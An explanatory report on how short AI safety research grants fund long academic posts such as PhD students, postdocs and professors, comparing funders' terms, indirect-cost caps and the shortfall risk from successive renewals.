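# Short grants and long academic posts in AI safety research funding

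## What a PhD student, a postdoc and a professor commit a university to

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. AI companies and independent non-profits do much of it. University groups do much of the rest, largely on outside grants. A funder pays a university a fixed sum for a stated project, and the university has to spend it within a stated time, called the grant period. AI safety grants often run for one or two years, but the people who do the work need support for longer, and the university promises them that support.

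Suppose a computer science professor in the United States uses a two-year grant to take on a new PhD student, who will need about five years to finish. If the student costs $90,000 a year, a round figure also used in later examples, the grant covers $180,000 of the $450,000 total. The remaining $270,000 falls due in years three to five, when the student is well into a thesis and cannot easily start again elsewhere. The professor hopes to win another grant by then, but the department may well have promised five years of support before the student arrived.

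The professor in this example is the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who holds the grant and is responsible for it. When the grant period ends, the funder may offer a renewal, which is a further award that continues the work. Or it may allow a no-cost extension, which lets the group spend leftover money after the planned end but adds no new money. *Funding*, a chapter by a computer science professor at the University of Texas at Austin about running a research group, recommends against counting on one. If the next grant comes late, the group has a funding gap, and somebody must find bridge funding, which is temporary money to keep people employed until the grant arrives.

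Philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving (until 2025 Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for a large part of academic AI safety work. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), pay for some. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also make grants to academics, whom they would often like to hire. The university, rather than the funder, usually employs or enrols the student, postdoc or professor, and it still has them when the funding ends.

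### The PhD student

People who finished American PhDs in computing in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The two-year grant in the example above therefore covers about a third of a typical degree.

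A PhD student in the US enrols at the university and, in most years, also works for it part-time. The stipend can come from a fellowship, which carries no duties; a teaching assistantship, for which the student helps to run courses; or a research assistantship, for which the student works on a faculty member's project, often the thesis itself. Who pays depends on the type of stipend. In the University of Vermont's *FY27 Graduate Support Details* (2026), teaching assistants' stipends come from the college's own budget, and "research assistant" means a student on external money. At the University of California, campuses pay for teaching assistants and grants pay for most student researchers (*Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation*, 2026).

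Departments tend to fund the start of a PhD themselves. According to Princeton University's *Funding*, doctoral students in computer science receive a Graduate School fellowship in their first year, and after that usually a mixture of teaching assistantships and research assistantships from a faculty adviser. MIT's *Funding Your Graduate PhD Degree* (2023) states that the electrical engineering and computer science department guarantees funding for the first year and keeps departmental funds for students who have not yet found an adviser. Once a student joins a group, the PI pays, unless the student has won a fellowship. Under that arrangement, a two-year grant is most useful in years two and three, and funding is at risk from year four onward.

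What does the university owe if the grant ends in year three? That depends on whether it has given a funding guarantee, a promise to support the student for a stated number of years whatever happens to the supervisor's grants. The published wording varies a good deal:

- Princeton offers a stipend for the standard five years, provided that the student passes the programme's milestones.
- MIT's department describes its students as fully funded for the entire degree, assuming good progress.
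- Carnegie Mellon University's *School of Computer Science (SCS)* offers full support to every PhD student in good academic standing.
- The computer science department in NC State's *Financial Aid and Cost* offers a four-year package, in exchange for 20 hours a week of teaching or research.
- UT Austin states that most of its computer science PhD students receive support for their first five years, which describes what usually happens and promises nothing to any one student.

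The funding conditions at Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon cover the student's progress but not the supervisor's grants, so if a grant lapses, the department has to find the student a teaching post, a place on a colleague's project or money of its own. At NC State, the guaranteed package runs out well before the median student finishes, and someone has to find the money for most of the last two years.

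Federal grants usually pay for those years, and they have become harder to win. The University of California reported that competitive grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell by about 22% in 2025, and new NSF grants by about 25%. It published those figures during a pay negotiation with its graduate workers' union, so it had a reason to emphasize them.

A PhD in the UK usually takes three to four years. Most PhD students there are not employees, and a common form of support is a studentship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. UKRI gives the money to the university, which pays the student's stipend and keeps the fees. The award generally lasts as long as the studentship, so the funding doesn't run out partway through. A PI who tries to fund a studentship from another funder's shorter grant still faces a gap.

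Full-length awards are an expense for the funder too. UKRI funded 22% fewer new doctoral students in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, although its annual spending had risen by 32% in cash terms. Higher stipends are part of the reason.

In Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, a doctoral researcher is typically a salaried employee on a fixed-term contract, commonly of three or four years. The university must generally pay the salary until the contract ends, even if the project money runs out. A Dutch or German university that signs a four-year contract on a two-year grant knowingly commits to two years of salary it has no funding for. In the US, this obligation is often split between a guarantee from the department and an expectation that the principal investigator will find funding.

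### What a year of a PhD student costs

In the Texas budget in *Funding*, a research assistant's pay for twelve months was $40,000 at 2022 prices. Fringe benefits, the employer's share of things like health insurance and social security, added $12,000, and tuition added $11,270. Direct costs, those that belong to this one project, therefore came to about $63,300.

The grant also has to cover indirect costs, which pay for buildings, administration and shared services. Texas charged 58.5%, but only on a reduced base that leaves out tuition and equipment. For the student alone, the base was $52,000 and the charge about $30,400, which brings the year to roughly $94,000. Indirect costs are about a third of that total. The professor's example adds two conference trips and comes to exactly $100,000. If a donor gives the money as a gift that carries no indirect costs, the same $94,000 pays for about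 a year and a half of the student's time.

Austin Henley, a former computer science professor at another large state university, had much the same experience. In *What does a research grant pay for?*, he explains that each of his NSF grants came to a little under $100,000 a year and paid for one student, conference travel, a small user study and a fraction of a month's salary for himself.

Universities differ most in tuition, because grants seldom pay the advertised price. Emory University's *PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Sponsors by Academic Year* lists a full price of $73,200 for 2025–26, of which the faculty sponsor pays $11,554 and the graduate school absorbs the rest. MIT charges grants 45% of tuition. These discounts are a university commitment that never appears in the grant budget.

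A computer science research assistant at UNC Chapel Hill cost $65,879 for twelve months in 2023–24, before indirect costs, according to the university's *Student Compensation* (2023). The engineering school at the University of Alabama at Birmingham sets a minimum of $50,588, made up of a $30,000 stipend and $20,588 for tuition and insurance, according to *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026). A worked example from MIT is higher, at about $88,000 at 2024–25 rates, but it is for a doctoral programme in health sciences, not computer science, and assumes an off-campus project, for which MIT adds only a 10% fee.

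| University and year | Direct costs | With a 10% charge | With a 58.5% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAB, engineering, 2026–27 | $51,000 | $54,000 | $68,000 |
| UT Austin, computer science, 2022 | $63,000 | $68,000 | $94,000 |
| UNC Chapel Hill, computer science, 2023–24 | $66,000 | $71,000 | $94,000 |
| MIT, health sciences, 2024–25 | $80,000 | $88,000 | $110,000 |

The direct costs come from the universities' own figures. The last two columns are calculated, except for MIT's 10% fee. They apply the Texas rate to every row for comparison, although actual rates differ.

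A budget of $90,000 a year per student is realistic, though probably low for a grant that pays full indirect costs. Vermont and UNC both tell PIs to budget for student pay to rise by 4% a year. If the Texas and UNC totals grow at that rate to 2026–27, a student costs about $80,000 a year with a 10% indirect charge and $105,000 to $110,000 with the full one. So $90,000 suits a public university with a funder that pays modest indirect costs, but it is too much for Birmingham and too little for MIT. Over five years, a flat $90,000 a year comes to $450,000, while the total with 4% annual increases is about $487,000.

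Even 4% may be optimistic. The University of California's minimum pay for student researchers rose by about 63% in three years, and a PI who had fixed a budget before that would have run out of money early. The university's published examples of total compensation range from about $74,000 to $103,000 a year, but they aren't a guide to what a grant would pay, because they describe what the university says its workers receive, including childcare, family health insurance and tuition valued at full price.

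The NIH also limits what a PI can charge to a grant for a student. Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU, 2026) gives the ceiling as $63,480 for the whole compensation package, the same as the minimum NIH stipend for a new postdoc. Anything above that has to come from other funds.

UK figures are far lower, but they are not directly comparable because the US totals include summer wages and indirect costs. Prospects' *Research Council funding* gives the 2026/27 minimum as £21,805 for living costs, or £23,805 in London, plus £5,238 in fees. Outside London, that is about £27,000 a year, or £108,000 over four years.

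### The postdoc

A postdoc is a researcher with a PhD whom a university employs on a fixed-term contract, usually in a PI's group. Each contract commonly lasts one to three years, and people often hold several in a row. A postdoc fits a short grant better than any other university post in this field, because a two-year grant can pay for a whole two-year contract.

The fit is good for the university mainly because the postdoc bears the risk instead. Postdocs are typically paid with soft money, meaning outside grants, and their salary stops when the grants do. The PI's grant pays the postdoc throughout. The department doesn't guarantee the salary, and the postdoc has no claim to a teaching assistantship if the grant ends. In the US, the university then generally owes the notice that its own policy or the contract requires.

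European employers have greater obligations to fixed-term staff. In the UK, the expiry of a fixed-term contract legally counts as a dismissal, so a postdoc with two years' service may be entitled to redundancy pay. After four years of successive contracts, the job becomes permanent unless the employer can justify another fixed term. EU law requires member states to limit the use of successive fixed-term contracts, and they do so in different ways. Germany has long had a general limit on fixed-term academic employment of six years before the doctorate and six after it, with separate rules for externally funded posts. A series of short grants can therefore create a longer obligation than any one funder intended.

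A postdoc also costs more than a student. UAB's minimum for 2026–27 is $71,233, of which $56,400 is salary and the rest is fringe benefits. Indirect costs apply to the whole sum because none of it is tuition, and at the Texas rate the total would be about $113,000 a year. With the NIH minimum salary of $63,480 and the same benefits rate, it would be about $127,000. Two years of a postdoc can therefore cost $225,000 to $255,000, well over the $180,000 in the opening example.

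### The professor

Hiring a professor commits a university for much longer. A faculty line is a professorial post that a university has agreed to keep in its budget. In the US, the new hire is usually an assistant professor on the tenure track, with a probation of about six years, after which the university either grants tenure or ends the appointment. A tenured professor keeps the post until retirement, commonly for thirty years, unless the university can show serious misconduct or incompetence, closes the programme or is in real financial trouble.

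The university pays a professor's salary, normally for nine months of the year, from tuition fees, endowment or state funds. In the Computing Research Association (CRA) salary survey, the median for an assistant professor of computer science in 2025 was $147,000 at private universities and $129,000 at public ones. Thirty years at the public median, without raises or benefits, is about $3.9 million. A two-year grant could not cover that, and the university still owes the salary if the professor's grants end.

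Even so, most US research universities expect professors to cover their summer salary from grants, and NSF allows at most two months' salary a year per person across all its awards. A professor who loses a grant may lose that summer salary. Despite the similar title, research professors often depend on grants for their entire salary.

The UK abolished tenure for new academic appointments in the late 1980s. Lecturers and professors usually hold permanent contracts after probation, but the university can make them redundant. Many full professors in Germany are civil servants for life, while a junior professor typically has six years to earn a permanent post. In both countries the university or the state pays the professor's salary, and research grants pay for the rest of the research group.

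A start-up package pays for that group before the first grants arrive. A new faculty member can use the money to hire students and to buy equipment or computing time. The package usually carries no indirect costs, according to *Funding*, because the money already belongs to the university. The professor usually has to spend it before the tenure decision.

Departments negotiate these startup packages one hire at a time and seldom publish them. The nearest published evidence is weak and comes from chemistry. Chemjobber (2017), in *The median chemistry professor startup package may be less than 1 million*, used a magazine survey answered by 111 new chemistry professors to argue that packages of over $2 million were not the norm. Chemists have laboratories to equip, so their packages are a poor guide to those in computer science. It is easier to get a rough figure for computer science by adding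 up the parts of a package. Supporting two students for three years, at UNC's direct cost, comes to about $395,000 before any computing time or summer salary.

At some universities, a new professor's start-up package may soon pay for fewer students unless it grows. Under the rules in MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026), PIs still get the 55% tuition discount on outside grants, but new start-up packages have to budget for full tuition. On the health sciences figures above, that raises the cost of a student-year from about $80,000 to about $114,000.

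The deadline for spending start-up money can also fall years before a student finishes, a gap that a funder might not notice. A professor who is in year four of the tenure track when admitting a student must usually spend the package by about year six, but a student who takes the median time will finish in year nine or ten.

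## How long AI safety grants last and what they may pay for

An academic who wants to hire someone for AI safety research often starts with an open call, in which a funder states the subjects it wants studied, the size and length of its grants, and the costs it will cover. Recent calls differ a good deal. One would pay for a PhD student for up to three years, while another recommended projects of four to six months.

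Open Philanthropy ran a call for technical AI safety research proposals in the first half of 2025, before it became Coefficient Giving. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Applicants could request money for a single project, research expenses such as computing time, or a start-up package for a new academic lab.

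The UK's AI Security Institute opened two calls that year. The larger one, the Alignment Project, is a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of high-risk research, among the fund's backers. The other call, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*, 2025) from a total budget of £5 million (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

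Schmidt Sciences (2026) took proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme until May 2026. It also manages a joint call on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the terms. Applications for the joint call closed on 8 August 2026, and decisions are due in the autumn.

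Coefficient Giving also pays individuals directly. Its career grants, described in *Career development and transition funding*, can support a PhD, a postdoc, or a few months of independent study.

| Call | Length | Size | Staff costs | Indirect costs | Payment | Renewal or further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Typically 6–24 months per project | Typically $50,000–$5M | Salaries of applicant and collaborators | At most 10% of direct costs | After legal checks | No promise of renewal |
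| Alignment Project, 2025 | 4–6 months recommended if the institute pays directly, otherwise 6–24 | £50,000–£1M, sometimes more | Project staff; PhD students during the project | None, 20% of labour costs, or a calculated rate | Monthly in arrears | Possible, not guaranteed |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | None in the grant notice | £50,000–£200,000 | In separate cost guidance | In separate cost guidance | At the end, later changed to monthly in arrears | None in the grant notice |
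| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | 1–3 years | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M and more | PhD students, postdocs, other staff | At most 10% of the total award | One-year gifts or grants | Each later year depends on progress |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | 1–2 years | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | PhD students, postdocs, other staff | At most 10% of the total if Schmidt Sciences pays | One-year gifts or grants if Schmidt Sciences pays | Later year depends on progress if Schmidt Sciences pays |
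| Career grants, open in 2026 | No stated limit | No stated limit | The individual's own study or living costs | Not applicable | To the individual | Some people have received two |

The 10% limit in the first row is Coefficient Giving's general rule for universities.

For a PhD student, a grant's length is often a tighter limit than its size. A student at a public university costs roughly $80,000 a year, including a 10% charge for indirect costs, so $1 million covers about twelve student-years, enough for two five-year PhDs with some left over. But if the award lasts only three years, it can't pay for either student's fourth and fifth years. In the UK, the Challenge Fund's maximum award of £200,000 is nearly twice the cost of a four-year studentship.

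### How firm the stated lengths are

Open Philanthropy expected projects to "typically" take six months to two years but set no maximum, so a PI could have asked for three years and explained why. Coefficient Giving took the same approach in another call, for proposals received by 6 February 2026. It expected the typical successful project to last six months to two years and cost $100,000 to $1 million.

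The AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. When applicants asked whether four to six months was a strict limit, it answered no (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Each backer could score applications by its own criteria, so a PI planning a post might not know which range would apply.

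The AI Security Institute's documents were also inconsistent. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* covered only the shorter range and excluded long-term capital spending because the institute expected projects to last only four to six months. An applicant who read it first could easily have ruled out a two-year postdoc that the fund was willing to consider.

Schmidt Sciences set a range of one to three years and asked applicants to propose work they could finish in the time stated. Its joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation has a range of one to two years. The published answers to applicants for the joint call describe flexible funding over about three years, apparently because Schmidt Sciences reused them from its own programme, so the range in the call itself is the safer guide.

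### A three-year award that the funder decides on each year

Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The team reports on its progress and spending each year, and the next year's money depends on how well the work is meeting the goals in the proposal. Schmidt Sciences expects to continue a project that goes well, but later years "are not assured".

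Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026), a notice for the university's own researchers, lists the grant duration as three years.

Suppose a PI wins $480,000 over three years to support two new PhD students at $80,000 a year each. Both will need about five years, which will cost $800,000 in total. The full award would cover 60% of that, but when the students arrive the university has only the first $160,000, or 20%. If we assume, for illustration, a 90% chance of continuation at each of the two yearly decisions, the project has an 81% chance of receiving all three years of funding.

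A three-year grant with yearly funding decisions is still much better for a group than three separate one-year grants. The PI doesn't have to compete against new applicants each year and can expect the funding to continue if the work goes well, so it's reasonable to plan on the second and third years. But a department that has guaranteed a student five years of support has more reason to count only the money it already has.

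The joint call is slightly less reassuring about funding after the first year. Schmidt Sciences wrote in the answers for its own programme that it anticipated future years of funding, based on progress, but in the joint call it wrote that future years "may be awarded" and that the decision could also depend on other factors. The legal position is much the same in both, since neither promises a second year.

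As an exception, Schmidt Sciences may pay for several years up front if a university can show evidence of a rule that it must have that funding in place before it advertises a postdoc. It gives French law as an example of such a rule. The exception covers specific postdoctoral fellowships and "other critical scientific roles", which might include a salaried PhD post in Germany or the Netherlands, but a four-year doctoral contract would still outlast the longest award by a year. The exception probably doesn't help most American departments, which promise students several years of support without a rule that they must have the money first.

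Schmidt Sciences defends yearly payments by saying that it can adjust the terms as circumstances change, and that it usually pays through a simple gift letter, which involves less paperwork than a signed grant agreement. This helps a PI whose project changes direction, but not a student who needs to know whether there will be a stipend in year three.

### What a grant may pay a student or a postdoc

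Schmidt Sciences lets PIs spend its awards on PhD students and postdocs, and teams can hire postdocs at the start of a project. Open Philanthropy's call covered salaries for the applicant and collaborators. Neither funder required the university to share a project's cost.

The Alignment Project gives the most explicit answer on PhD funding. An applicant asked whether a grant could pay for a PhD scholarship that continued after the funded project ended. The AI Security Institute replied that a grant can support a PhD student who works on the project but is not intended to cover a full four-year PhD. The funded work should fall within the project's dates and contribute directly to its aims.

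Even a 24-month project therefore covers only half of a four-year PhD, and a six-month project an eighth. The money is most useful to a student who is already enrolled and has other funding for the rest of the degree.

UK universities also have to work out which of a student's costs they can claim. The AI Security Institute defines staff costs as payroll costs, including national insurance and pension contributions, for people whose hours on the project the university can document. Most UK PhD students are not on the payroll, and the cost guidance has no category for stipends or tuition fees. It also excludes training, on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need. The institute has said it will pay for students, so it presumably has a way to do so, but a university would be wise to get its agreement on fees in writing.

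A postdoc fits these rules more easily if the project is long enough. Applicants may include recruitment time in the project's timetable. A grant of four to six months is too short for most new appointments, but it can pay for part of an existing group member's salary or some of the PI's time. The institute had no preference between the two.

The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host university that covers the whole grant. This excludes most UK PhD students, who can only take part as collaborators. It would also prevent a postdoc with a year left on a contract from leading an 18-month project, unless the university extended the contract first.

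The institute won't pay contingency costs either, so a PI can't budget extra money in case a student needs a few more months. It also won't pay for unfair dismissal "or other compensation", so the university will probably have to cover any redundancy pay for a UK postdoc itself.

Open Philanthropy offered start-up packages to new faculty members and to people still looking for a faculty job, and it gave no standard length for them.

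### Caps on indirect costs

Philanthropies usually pay indirect costs at a much lower rate than government funders do. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, so a project with $100 of direct costs can receive up to $110. Schmidt Sciences also has a 10% limit but applies it to the whole award. A university may therefore take $100,000 of a $1 million award, which is about 11% of the $900,000 left for direct costs.

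UK government funders are more generous. The AI Security Institute lets a university claim 20% of labour costs without further documents, or calculate its own rate and submit it for review. The simplest option in ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance* is 25% of labour costs plus 5% of everything else. ARIA will also consider a full economic costing, which tries to count everything the project costs the university.

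The effect is easiest to see with one employee. The minimum of $71,233 a year for a postdoc at the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives these totals under each rule:

| Rule | Indirect costs per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 10% of direct costs | $7,100 | $78,400 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 10% of the total award | $7,900 | $79,100 |
| AI Security Institute, 20% of labour costs | $14,200 | $85,500 |
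| ARIA, 25% of labour costs | $17,800 | $89,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin, full rate of 58.5% | $41,700 | $112,900 |

These totals are calculations from the published rates, and they leave out travel and equipment.

A low cap on overhead helps the PI because more of the grant goes to the people doing the research. At 2022 prices in Texas, $180,000 would pay for a computer science PhD student for about one year and 11 months at the full overhead rate, or about two years and seven months at 10%. If the grant ends after two years, however, the PI can't use most of the extra eight months and has to spend the remaining money on something else, ask for an extension or return it.

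Charging 10% overhead instead of the full Texas rate on that postdoc saves the PI about $69,000 over two years, and the university loses the same amount. According to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school divert money from other priorities to cover any overhead an outside funder leaves unpaid. They also put a charge on gifts, so a funder may not avoid overhead altogether by calling its money a gift.

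The $69,000 probably overstates what one more postdoc costs the university. A full indirect rate spreads shared costs over all of the university's research, and most of those costs would exist without this postdoc. A whole department funded at a 10% indirect rate would be harder to sustain. In fiscal year 2023, NIH spent about $26 billion on direct research costs and about $9 billion on overhead, or around 35% of direct costs (NIH, 2025).

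Universities have little room to negotiate indirect costs with Coefficient Giving, whose *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes the 10% limit as "non-negotiable". In the joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the limit applies only to projects that Schmidt Sciences funds, but applicants may not know in advance which partner will fund them. A budget with indirect costs at 10% of the total will satisfy the strictest rule in the call.

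### Payment in arrears

The AI Security Institute pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears. A university pays its staff first, reports on the project's milestones, and then receives the money. A one-year project costing £240,000 spends about £20,000 a month. If the institute takes a month to process each claim, the university will be up to £40,000 out of pocket at any one time.

The AI Security Institute originally planned to pay Challenge Fund grants at the end of each project, after it had approved a final report, although it would consider part-payments along the way. A university with one of the largest grants could have spent £200,000 before receiving anything. Three months after the launch, the institute announced in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it would pay monthly instead. Potential applicants had told it that the programme needed to be more accessible, and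 it hoped the change would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations.

A large university can usually cover a few months of salaries while it waits for the grant money, and its staff would not notice the delay. A small charity may have to borrow or turn the grant down. The institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, which it decides individually.

The greater risk for a university is that some of the money never arrives. Payment of an Alignment Project grant depends on milestone reports, and if the team cannot finish the project, the institute and its partners may end the funding or ask for part of it back. By then the university will have paid the salaries. Schmidt Sciences pays yearly, which avoids most of the cash-flow problem, but each year the university must wait to learn whether it will receive another payment.

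Universities outside the US can also wait for their first payment from an American philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences has to confirm that a foreign institution is equivalent to a US public charity, which can take up to 90 days if nobody has done it before. Coefficient Giving estimates 45 to 90 days for its checks on international non-profits. If a PI gives a new postdoc a start date before the checks are complete, the department may need to pay the first few months of salary.

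### Unspent money, extensions and changes of university

Hiring often takes longer than planned, so a group can reach the end of a grant with salary money left over. Coefficient Giving's project grants usually have an end date by which the university must spend the money or formally commit it, for instance by signing a contract. The university must return the rest unless Coefficient Giving approves an extension, which PIs should request at least a month before the grant ends.

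The project's activities must finish by the end date, so a PI would need an extension to keep a postdoc working on the project after that, even if a signed employment contract had already committed the salary.

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants have no end date. The research group can keep spending on the same project until the money runs out, without asking permission. This is one of the most useful grant terms for hiring. If a student on a two-year budget of $180,000 wins a fellowship for one of those years, the PI can keep the unspent $90,000 for the student's third year.

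The other funders are stricter. Schmidt Sciences considers no-cost extensions case by case and tells applicants not to count on them. The AI Security Institute requires teams to finish within the dates in the funding agreement and to report any risk of delay. It may provide extra money if a project needs it, but the PI has to make a new case with a budget.

The Alignment Project also ends a grant if the applicant moves to another university. The agreement is between the funders and the original university, and in its answer to applicants the institute doesn't offer to transfer the money. This is awkward for early-career researchers, who tend to move often. A PI who moved after a year would have to find new funding. A postdoc or student who stayed behind would lose the rest of the grant, and the old university would have to decide whether to keep paying them.

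### Where "one to two years" is wrong

Many project calls fund one to two years of work, but some grants are shorter and others longer. The AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for Alignment Project work that it funded directly. Schmidt Sciences allows up to three years. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, Coefficient Giving often gives multi-year support under its call for work that builds up the AI safety field, such as courses and career advice. A few funders offer five-year fellowships to academics.

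Open calls also account for only part of what funders spend. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The $40 million planned for that year's call would be about a quarter of the total. The rest may have been granted on quite different terms, so the six-to-24-month range is weak evidence of the average length of the team's grants.

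The clearest exceptions are grants to individual students. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended about $547,800 over four years for one student's PhD at MIT, to cover tuition, fees, healthcare and living costs. The average of about $137,000 a year is high partly because the total includes later funding for the student's independent study and pandemic preparedness projects. Coefficient Giving's career programme still supports graduate study, and one recipient used a grant from it for a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge.

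A grant of this kind can match the length of a degree because the funder bases it on the student's plans. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who could not otherwise find enough money, or whose existing support has significant restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties. It may turn down a student who already has equivalent funding, such as a university guarantee. If a student later wins a fellowship or takes paid work, Coefficient Giving may reduce the grant or change its length.

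The career programme is also small. According to Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*, its grants came to $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024. That would fund about 15 five-year American PhDs at $450,000 each, if it were spent only on those. But the money also supports people working on other global risks, such as pandemics, and many of the examples on the programme's page are for three to six months of study or career exploration.

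## What happens when successive short grants must pay for one long post

Few PhD students have a four-year grant of their own, so a PI who supports a student for five years usually has to win several project grants in a row. The renewal probabilities below are illustrative and don't describe any real funder.

### One student

In the opening example, a two-year grant left three years of a student's PhD unfunded, at $90,000 a year, or $270,000 in all. Suppose the PI applies for a two-year award to pay for years three and four, and later for a one-year award to pay for year five. Suppose also that each application has a 60% chance of success, and that a refusal ends the student's funding.

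Both applications succeed with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. There is a 40% chance that the funder refuses the two-year award, which leaves the whole $270,000 to find. There is a 24% chance that it grants that award but refuses money for the final year, which leaves $90,000. The expected shortfall, meaning the average over many such students, is therefore:

0.4 × $270,000 + 0.24 × $90,000 = $129,600

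If each application succeeds with probability p, the expected shortfall is (1 − p) × $270,000 + p × (1 − p) × $90,000.

| Chance of success each time | All five years funded | $90,000 short | $270,000 short | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 24% | 40% | $129,600 |
| 80% | 64% | 16% | 20% | $68,400 |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% | $35,100 |

Even with a 90% chance of success on each of two applications, the PI runs out of money for almost one student in five. To have a 90% chance of funding the whole PhD, the PI would need about a 95% chance on each application.

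A department with one such student can't make itself safe by setting aside $129,600, because the bill will be $0, $90,000 or $270,000, and the reserve would cover less than half of the largest amount.

The example understates costs. If costs rise by 4% a year and the awards keep pace, the expected shortfall at a 60% success rate is about $147,000. The student in the example also finishes in five years, but the median for American computing PhDs is 5.7. The extra 0.7 of a year would cost $63,000 even if every application succeeded.

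However, a PI can usually try another funder after a refusal. If a second funder offered a separate 60% chance each time, the chance of winning at least one award would rise to 84% and the expected shortfall would fall to about $55,000. This holds only if the second funder decides before the money runs out and doesn't share the first one's doubts about the project.

Funding for the same three years is riskier if the PI has to win it in smaller pieces. With a 60% chance of winning a single three-year award, the expected shortfall is $108,000. With three one-year awards at a 60% chance each, it rises to about $164,000, and only 22% of students have funding for the whole PhD. This comparison applies only where the PI has to compete again for each award, which isn't the case with Schmidt Sciences' yearly reviews.

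Some student funding comes one year at a time. The company Mace AI (2026) is paying for a doctoral student in an AI safety group at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option for renewal. A new student on such terms would need four renewals to complete a five-year PhD. If each renewal had a 90% chance, the chance of getting all four would be about 66%. A student who is about to finish may need only one year of funding.

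It is hard to say which probability is realistic, because AI safety funders don't appear to publish renewal rates. The nearest figures are for first awards. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). So at most 7.5% of applications succeeded, and 59% of those shortlisted. A group that has already done good work for a funder would probably do much better than 7.5%, but it has no assurance of that if it has to enter a new open call.

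Biomedical research offers better data because NIH reports renewals separately. For many years it has approved renewals of its standard research grant at about twice the rate of new applications, though it typically still approves fewer than half. If each renewal had a 40% chance of approval, the student in the example would have a 16% chance of full funding and an expected shortfall of about $184,000. However, NIH's standard grants often last four or five years, so a PI who holds one faces fewer renewals during one PhD.

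### Ten students and one funder

A department with ten such students has an expected shortfall of $1.296 million at 60%, whether one funder pays for them or ten do. The number of funders affects how far the actual shortfall is likely to be from that average.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is about $119,600 for one student. If the ten students' renewals are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √10 times the one-student figure, or about $378,000. If all ten depend on one decision at each stage, it is ten times the one-student figure, or about $1.196 million.

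| Chance of success each time | Expected shortfall, ten students | Standard deviation, independent renewals | Standard deviation, one shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.296M | $378,000 | $1.196M |
| 80% | $684,000 | $335,000 | $1.058M |
| 90% | $351,000 | $261,000 | $824,000 |

If each student's funding is renewed independently of the others', some students will usually lose it while others keep it, so the department can plan for a bill of roughly the average size. The chance that all ten lose funding at the first renewal is about one in 9,500. A reserve of $1.89 million would cover the whole shortfall about 95% of the time.

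When one funder makes a single decision for everyone, some students' renewals can't offset other students' losses. There is a 40% chance that all ten students lose their funding together and the department needs $2.7 million. The same reserve of $1.89 million would be enough only 60% of the time. Admitting more students on the same terms increases the amount the department might have to pay without making that outcome less likely.

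Better odds don't solve this problem. As the chance of success rises from 60% to 90%, the expected shortfall falls by almost three-quarters, but the standard deviation under a shared decision falls by less than a third. The department would rarely need the $2.7 million, but it would need the full amount each time.

A second funder reduces the risk considerably. If each funder supports five students and the two decide independently, the chance that all ten students lose their money at the first renewal falls from 40% to 16%, and the standard deviation falls to about $846,000.

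Most departments are between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between any two students' shortfalls, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. If σ is the standard deviation for one student, the standard deviation for n students is σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). For ten students, a correlation of only 0.2 reduces the benefit of pooling by raising the standard deviation to about $633,000, two-thirds more than with independent renewals.

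AI safety funders overlap more than a list of their names suggests. Sixteen organisations support the Alignment Project, including several AI companies and government bodies in three countries. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution goes through the AI Security Institute's existing selection process rather than a new programme, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Each backer scores applications by its own criteria and may issue its own terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025). But all of them rely on the institute to open a round and draw up the shortlist.

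Some backers also fund several programmes. Schmidt Sciences runs its own call, helps pay for the joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, and supports the Alignment Project. A change in its priorities could therefore affect all three, although a PI with a grant from each might reasonably think of them as separate sources of income.

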